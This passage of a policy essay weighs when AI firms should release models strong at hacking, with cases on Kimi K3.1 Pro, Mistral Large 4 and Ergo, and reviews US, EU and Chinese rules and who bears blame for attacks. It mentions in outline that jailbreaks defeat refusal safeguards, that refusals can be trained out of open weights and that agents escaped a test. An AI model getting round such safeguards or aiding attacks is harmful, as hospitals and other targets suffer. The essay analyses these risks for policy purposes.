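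These benefits justify publishing most models, and they still matter when a model is good at hacking. But for a model like K3.1 Pro, they seldom depend on getting the weights in November instead of January. The owner of a 20-year-old program can usually wait two months. In that time, Moonshot could have had outsiders test a retrained copy and let the makers of widely used software look for flaws with it. Moonshot's mistake was to publish before it had that information. The case that it should never have published is much weaker, because a comparable open model was already available and Kimi's successes in AISI's tests were against simulated networks with no human defenders.

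### Mistral and Amazon

Mistral published the weights of Large 4, a model with a trillion parameters, on 29 October. It gave much the same reasons for openness as Moonshot. But whereas Moonshot trained some of the hacking ability out of its model, Mistral advertised that three more weeks of training had improved Large 4's cybersecurity skills, which it described as defensive.

Mistral reported that Large 4 scored 51% on the Artificial Analysis Cyber Index, an outside test of how well a model finds flaws in code, reproduces them and patches them without breaking the program. It also refused 96.6% of malicious hacking requests from three public collections, the highest rate Mistral measured among open models. LeMagIT's *Mistral ouvre les poids de Mistral Large 4* (2026) treats the outside test as support for the company's claims about security work. But the test doesn't support Stock's claim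 that Large 4 is the best open-weight model on cyber, since two Chinese models scored higher on Mistral's own chart, at 56% and 57%.

The index helps defenders choose a model, but it is less useful for deciding whether to publish one because it doesn't cover turning a flaw into a working exploit. That step worried Anthropic most about Mythos Preview, and Moonshot tested it directly.

The refusal rate is weak evidence of safety. On the same measure, GLM-5.3 refused 87% of requests, yet simple techniques usually defeated its safeguards. Kimi K3 refused 94%, and its successor refused none of AISI's tasks. The public collections contain mostly openly malicious requests, whereas a competent attacker's requests look like ordinary security work. Mistral says that Large 4 accepts such work without unnecessary refusals, which helps defenders but also helps attackers who pose as them. Anyone with the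 weights can also try to train the refusals away.

Mistral did consult outsiders before publishing Large 4. Security companies tried the model during a three-week preview, and the consulting firm Booz Allen found it could match other leading models at detecting vulnerabilities. These tests mostly measured the model's value to customers. The day after the weights came out, LeMagIT reported that Orange Cyberdefense, a large European security company, planned to test the model in depth. Its findings may help customers use Large 4 safely, but they came too late to affect the decision to publish.

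Amazon followed on 1 December with Ergo, which it presented as a cheap American alternative to Chinese open models, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). A model's origin makes no difference to the people attackers use it against, though an American company may well prefer a domestic supplier. Amazon would have a better argument if Ergo were weaker at hacking than Kimi, whose weights had already been public for almost four weeks, but it would need a hacking test to show that.

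## Government rules and the duties they leave to firms

Moonshot, Mistral and Amazon each decided for themselves when to publish their weights. By late 2026, governments in the United States, Europe and China had written or drafted rules that affect such decisions. Most of these rules require firms to publish or report information, and only two would let an official stop a release. The table shows how each rule would apply to a model that is good at hacking.

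| Rule | Before release, the firm must | Who enforces it | Can anyone forbid the release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order of 2 June 2026 | Do nothing, but it may offer the government early access | Nobody, since taking part is voluntary | Not under this order |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and a report on the model | The state attorney general | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework | The state attorney general | No |
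| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Assess and reduce serious risks, and judge the remaining risk acceptable | The European Commission | Not in advance, but the Commission can have a model restricted or withdrawn |
| China's draft export controls | Get a licence to transfer restricted technology abroad | The commerce ministry | Yes, but only for transfers abroad |

### The US executive order

President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The order directs the National Security Agency (NSA) to decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". The NSA, which spies on foreign communications and protects secret government networks, makes this decision using classified tests.

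Under the order, a developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and may let officials help choose those partners. If the order had existed in April, officials could have tested Mythos Preview before even its limited release to the Glasswing companies. Here the order improves on Anthropic's own policy, which was unclear about models given to chosen partners.

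But a firm can refuse to take part, and the order rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence or permit. There is also no rule about what happens if the tests go badly, so a firm could learn from the NSA that its model is extremely dangerous and release it the next day without violating the order. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the agencies finished the framework by their August deadline and that it was still voluntary.

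An earlier draft of the executive order asked for access up to 90 days before release, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Trump had planned to sign a broader version on 21 May but postponed the signing, reportedly after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The Washington Times (2026) listed Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies build AI models, among the reported opponents, and OpenAI as a reported supporter.

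Firms may still feel that they have little choice. Hale (2026), in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*, reports that three weeks after the signing, the White House publicly pressed Meta to submit its models as OpenAI and Google had. By then the government had also used export controls to cut off Fable 5, so a firm could reasonably worry about refusing. That worry probably gets more models tested, but a clear legal requirement would be fairer, because firms can't tell what the government expects of them or what would happen if they refused.

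The order also created a clearinghouse for software flaws, run by the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It coordinates searches for flaws, confirms the findings, and helps to prioritise repairs and distribute patches. It does not screen AI models, though some descriptions say it does. Anthropic has promised to take part. The clearinghouse could be very useful to volunteer maintainers, because several firms now scan the same open-source programs. If three firms find the same flaw, the maintainer could get one confirmed report instead of three unconfirmed ones. However, the order provides no new money for this work.

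### California, New York and the European Union

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish a report when they release a new model. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and may not punish employees who raise concerns. The attorney general can sue a firm that breaks its own framework, which gives firms a reason to promise less and to keep their promises vague.

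The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers cyberattacks only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. The spies who misused Claude in 2025 chose the targets and approved important steps, so even a far more destructive version of their campaign might not have met the definition.

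*Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, an analysis by the law firm CMS, notes that SB 53 does not explicitly ban releasing a model with catastrophic risks. It calls the maximum fine of $1 million per violation "hardly a major disincentive". That fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest firm covered by the law's main duties.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have prohibited a large developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December after negotiating changes that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's. Firms will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, and fines can reach $3 million for repeated violations. The law firm Pillsbury noted in June that a bipartisan draft bill in Congress would temporarily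 override some state laws.

The EU has the strictest rules in the West. Under its AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which include help with cyberattacks. The code of practice sets out how. Firms don't have to sign the code, but those that don't must show in some other way that they comply with the law. According to CMS, firms that have signed, such as Anthropic, may put a model on the EU market only if they judge the remaining risk acceptable and expect it to stay that way.

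The firm makes this judgement using criteria it wrote itself. The Commission doesn't approve models in advance, but it can evaluate one and require the firm to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A recall works much less well for a model with open weights. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine firms up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, which would be $900 million for a firm with a turnover of $30 billion.

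The EU's powers also depend on where a firm offers its model. CMS thought it unclear whether the Act would apply to a model that was unavailable in the EU but was used to attack computers there. It also thought Anthropic could probably have relied on a research and testing exemption while only the Glasswing partners had Mythos Preview. The Commission can therefore protect a French hospital mainly against models sold in France, although attackers can reach the hospital's computers from anywhere.

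### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of controlled exports and invited comments until 15 November (商务部, 2026). In the meantime, exporters had to register before they sold or licensed these technologies abroad.

*商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026), a Xinhua report, gives the Chinese commerce ministry's explanation of revisions to its catalogue of technologies banned or restricted from export. Firms could not export technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and would need a licence to export technology for AI-assisted vulnerability discovery. The ministry said the malicious-code technology could be used against critical infrastructure and might harm "common human security" if it reached hostile groups. The explanation does not make clear which rule would apply to a model like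 Kimi K3.1 Pro, which can both find flaws and write attacks.

The exceptions in China's proposed export controls matter more than the prohibition. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would not cover foreigners who use a Chinese model through its developer's website or programming interface. That is defensible, since the developer can monitor those users. The automatic licence for open-source releases, which the ministry describes as almost immediate, is harder to justify because open release is the one form of export that a government can't reverse. Technology that is already public would be exempt, so the final rules would not apply to the weights that Moonshot published during the consultation.

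A ban on exports also doesn't stop people inside China from using the same technology against foreign hospitals. The draft mainly protects China's security and technological lead, a normal purpose for export controls, so Moonshot can't cite it as proof that a release is safe for everyone else.

### A lawful release that is still wrong

Suppose a firm's tests suggest a 60% chance that criminals will use its new model to attack 60 small hospitals over the next year. Each attack would do about $20 million of damage and might kill a few people. The total damage would be about $1.2 billion, but no single attack would come near California's threshold.

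The firm does everything expected of it under SB 53 and the executive order. It has published a framework that covers catastrophic risks as the law defines them, and it follows that framework. It offers the model to the US government for 30 days and publishes its report on the day of release. When the attacks begin, it reports every incident on time.

The release may still be clearly wrong. The expected damage is 60% of $1.2 billion, or $720 million. If waiting two months would let software makers fix enough flaws to halve the expected damage, the delay would prevent $360 million of it and save lives. A firm that would lose $100 million in sales by waiting ought to wait. Its reports will help investigators and other developers afterwards, but they do not excuse harm the firm expected and could have reduced.

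The EU's code comes closest to preventing this release, because the firm would have to judge the risk acceptable before selling the model. But a careless firm could set its limit for acceptable risk too high, and the Commission might not notice until the attacks had begun. Hospitals could sue under ordinary negligence law, and California relied on older, more general laws when it sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. Lawsuits take years, though, and many victims could never prove which model their attackers had used.

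Complying with these laws is therefore a minimum. They require a firm to look for certain dangers and tell people what it found, which makes it harder for the firm to claim ignorance later. But they leave the decision whether to release the model mostly to the firm.

### Amodei's proposal and "regulatory capture"

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed narrowing that discretion in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He wants laws that require frontier developers to assess risks and accept outside testing, with evaluators working inside their companies. Under his proposal, the government could block risky training, and a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

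Mandatory outside testing would address hacking most directly. Anthropic released Fable 5 while the UK institute was still making progress against the model's safeguards, and a law could require such tests to finish before release. The waiting period would help the public less directly, because it limits how a firm uses a model to build the next one and does not cover sales. But software maintainers could use the time to fix flaws that the new model had found.

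Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The economist George Stigler made the idea famous in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), arguing that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. For example, established companies may support expensive safety rules because new competitors can't afford them.

Anthropic could gain from rules that require outside testing and resident evaluators, because the cost would be a larger share of revenue for smaller companies. If these requirements cost $30 million a year, they would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company with $30 billion in sales, but 30% of the revenue of one with $100 million. Anthropic also sells access to closed models, so a rule that made it impractical to publish weights would remove some of its cheapest competitors.

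But a rule that benefits its sponsor can still be good. The waiting period would hold back the leading firms most, since they have much stronger models, and companies close behind could use the time to catch up. Lawmakers can also limit the advantage to large firms by applying the rules only to models above a certain level of ability and having the government pay to test small developers' models. Lawmakers should be most suspicious of rules that ban open release without providing a test that an open model could pass.

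Companies can also influence the government by keeping it from acting. The broader version of the June order, which would have imposed more on AI developers, was reportedly dropped after objections from people including owners of AI companies. Those owners' financial interest is as good a reason to examine their objections closely as Amodei's is to examine his proposal.

### Acting by a rule before it exists

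When a firm asks for a law, people may ask why it doesn't already behave as the law would require. Someone who favours higher taxes can answer a similar question by saying they have no duty to pay extra alone, because one person's payment would hardly improve public services and would leave them worse off than neighbours with the same income who paid nothing extra. In *If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're So Rich?* (2000), the philosopher G. A. Cohen considered the excuses rich egalitarians give for keeping their money and was not satisfied with them. Rich egalitarians may be right that only the state can make society equal, but a gift would still help whoever received it.

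Several of the measures Amodei wants protect people even if only one firm adopts them. Outside testers can find a weakness in Anthropic's safeguards whether or not anyone tests its rivals', and an evaluator inside the company can notice that agents have escaped from a test. These measures also cost little compared with training a model, so a firm that calls for them should adopt them immediately.

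A firm can reasonably make a waiting period conditional on its rivals' cooperation, because part of the purpose is to stop firms from racing each other. It has less reason to set that condition when delaying the release of a hacking model, since the delay can help defenders even if no rival joins in.

A firm that has called for a law has less excuse if it later does what the law would forbid. If a company has told Congress that releasing models without outside tests is dangerous and then releases one that way, it can't say it didn't know the danger. But calling for a law is not a promise to obey it before it passes, so the duty to act early doesn't come from the call alone.

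Anthropic took some of these steps when it brought back Fable 5. It promised the US government early access to its models and safeguards, and said it would show officials its misuse reports before publishing them. It also wanted rules "codified in strong regulation and applied equally" to all frontier developers. It could give outsiders more reason to trust its voluntary measures, for instance by committing not to release a model until an outside tester had either finished testing or publicly explained why it could not.

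### What others owe, and the August letter

AI firms didn't write most of the flawed software, and they can't install patches on other people's computers. According to Just Security, software companies sell products expecting to repair the flaws later, and organisations often install patches weeks or months after their release. Schools, hospitals and utilities may depend on old systems for which no patches exist.

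Some of this delay used to be sensible. Historically, attackers exploited only about 5–6% of known flaws. A hospital with 1,000 known flaws could expect attackers to exploit 50 or 60 of them, and could give priority to those already being exploited. If models make exploits so easy to develop that attackers use 20% of the flaws, the same hospital faces 200, and attackers may exploit some of them within hours. The same practices that were once reasonable would then be careless.

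More than 100 organisations called for faster defence against AI cyber threats in an open letter on 27 August 2026, CBS News reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window" to defend against AI cyber threats*. The letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, asks every organisation to treat the work as an emergency that comes before everything except critical operations. It asks them to fix their worst weaknesses, replace systems where necessary, and find other protections for those they can't patch. It asks security companies to help operators install tools and check that repairs work, and governments to pay for defence where essential services can't afford it and widen access to defensive AI. The signatories ask frontier AI firms for "significant funding", training and practical help.

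The letter can be criticized for moving the burden from the companies that create the risk to those who suffer from it. It does not ask AI firms to delay a release, strengthen safeguards against misuse, or finish outside tests first. It gives no figure for the funding and no deadline for any of the work. It describes hospitals and water plants as most in need of help, but OpenAI's published list of signatories contains no hospital or water utility. Banks, security companies and AI developers signed, and some of them will sell the products that everyone else is supposed to buy. Moonshot, Zhipu and Mistral, which all publish the weights of capable models, are also missing from the list.

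Hospitals need to fix their systems even if every American firm behaves perfectly, because capable open-weight models already exist. But AI firms can affect how much of that work has to be rushed. Suppose 5,000 hospitals could each make the necessary repairs for $200,000 over a year, or for $300,000 in an emergency. Rushing would cost them an extra $500 million in total. If an AI firm could avoid most of that by delaying a release at a cost of $100 million, it should either delay or help pay the hospitals' extra costs. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed the general idea in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), where he recommended placing the cost of accidents on whoever can avoid them most cheaply.

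Software makers have the strongest duty to fix flaws in their code, because they wrote it, sold it, and are usually the only people who can change it. They can also run the same models on new code before selling it, because preventing flaws this way costs much less than patching them later. A volunteer who gives code away owes much less than a company that builds a profitable product on it, and the company should pay for some of the code's maintenance.

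Operators owe it to their patients and customers to patch promptly, keep reliable backups and separate important systems from the public internet. How much an operator can do depends on its means. A rural hospital with one technician may have a good excuse for leaving a serious flaw open for three months, but a large bank would not.

Because that hospital has an excuse, the state has a duty to protect it, since nobody else is obliged to keep every hospital secure. The June order directed CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better tools, but it will do little for the hospital if CISA's budget is cut by the $700 million the administration had proposed.

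### The problem of many hands

With so many organisations involved, each can blame the others after an attack. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in "Moral Responsibility of Public Officials" (1980). He was writing about government, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. Thompson thought the two common answers, blaming whoever is at the top and blaming everyone together, let individuals escape responsibility too easily. He preferred to ask what each person had contributed, what they knew, and whether they could have acted differently. He also rejected the excuse, which Glover had examined, that someone else would have done the same thing.

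When four parties share responsibility for an attack, the blame doesn't have to be divided into quarters. Compensation is divided roughly that way, because a hospital that lost $20 million should recover $20 million in total, not $80 million. But the philosopher Robert Nozick wrote in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that responsibility "is not a bucket" that empties as people take some out. If a prisoner escapes because two guards each left one of the prison's two gates unlocked, the escape required both failures, but neither guard was less careless because of the other's mistake.

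Criminals could shut down a hospital after its software maker ignored a flaw, the hospital failed to install a patch, and an AI firm released a model without proper safeguards. If any of the three had done its job, the attack would have failed. Each can therefore be fully to blame for its own failure, and the hospital's delay does not reduce the AI firm's blame.

Treating a shared duty as a smaller one is also dangerous. Suppose each of the three fails 10% of the time, independently, and an attack succeeds only when all three fail, so 0.1% of attacks succeed. If each takes less care because it relies on the other two, and its failure rate rises to 30%, then 2.7% of attacks succeed, 27 times as many.

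Thompson's questions still allow for differences in blame. A developer that knew its safeguards were weak is more to blame than a technician who missed one patch among hundreds, but may be less to blame than a software maker that ignored three reports of the same flaw. These differences depend on what each party did, regardless of how many others were involved.

### Political leverage and fair procedure

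A government could decide on releases instead of trusting firms to judge their own, but officials can also abuse that power. The Stimson Center warned that the government could use model reviews and export controls to discipline companies that displease it.

In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted permission to use AI models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing without human oversight, according to an open letter described in Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*. Anthropic refused. Just Security reports that in March the Defense Department designated the company a "supply chain risk", and Trump directed federal agencies to stop using its technology. Three months later the same administration cut off Fable 5.

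The order of events doesn't prove the June decision was retaliation. Amazon had reported a jailbreak, and officials may have been sincerely worried about it. But the government explained so little that outsiders could not rule retaliation out, and a company deciding whether to refuse a military contract could reasonably take that possibility into account.

The June executive order creates two less obvious risks. Officials may help choose which partners get a model first, so they could favour allies or companies that support the administration. The NSA may also get a covered model before most defenders do. Since part of its job is to break into foreign computers, it has a reason to keep secret some of the flaws it finds. The order allows restrictions on how agencies use a model, but doesn't itself require the NSA to report every flaw it finds during those 30 days.

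Anthropic asked for a "durable, transparent process" after the Fable 5 episode. At a minimum, the government should publish the conditions under which it can block a model and apply them to every developer. When it blocks a model, it should give written reasons, show the firm the evidence in confidence, and use the narrowest measure that deals with the danger. Officials who are negotiating military contracts with a company should not decide whether to block its models.

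Emergency orders should also expire automatically. In American federal courts, a temporary restraining order issued without hearing the other side normally expires within 14 days unless a judge extends it for good reason. Under that rule, the government would have had to justify the Fable 5 ban by 26 June, four days before lifting it. It could still have acted within hours of Amazon's warning.

Secret evidence is the hardest part, because the NSA's tests are classified and publishing a working jailbreak would help attackers. A judge with a security clearance could examine both in private, as judges on the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court already do with surveillance requests. That court usually hears only from the government, but a review of AI releases would also need a lawyer and a technical expert for the firm, both with security clearances. Without them, the judge probably couldn't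 tell whether a jailbreak gave attackers anything new.
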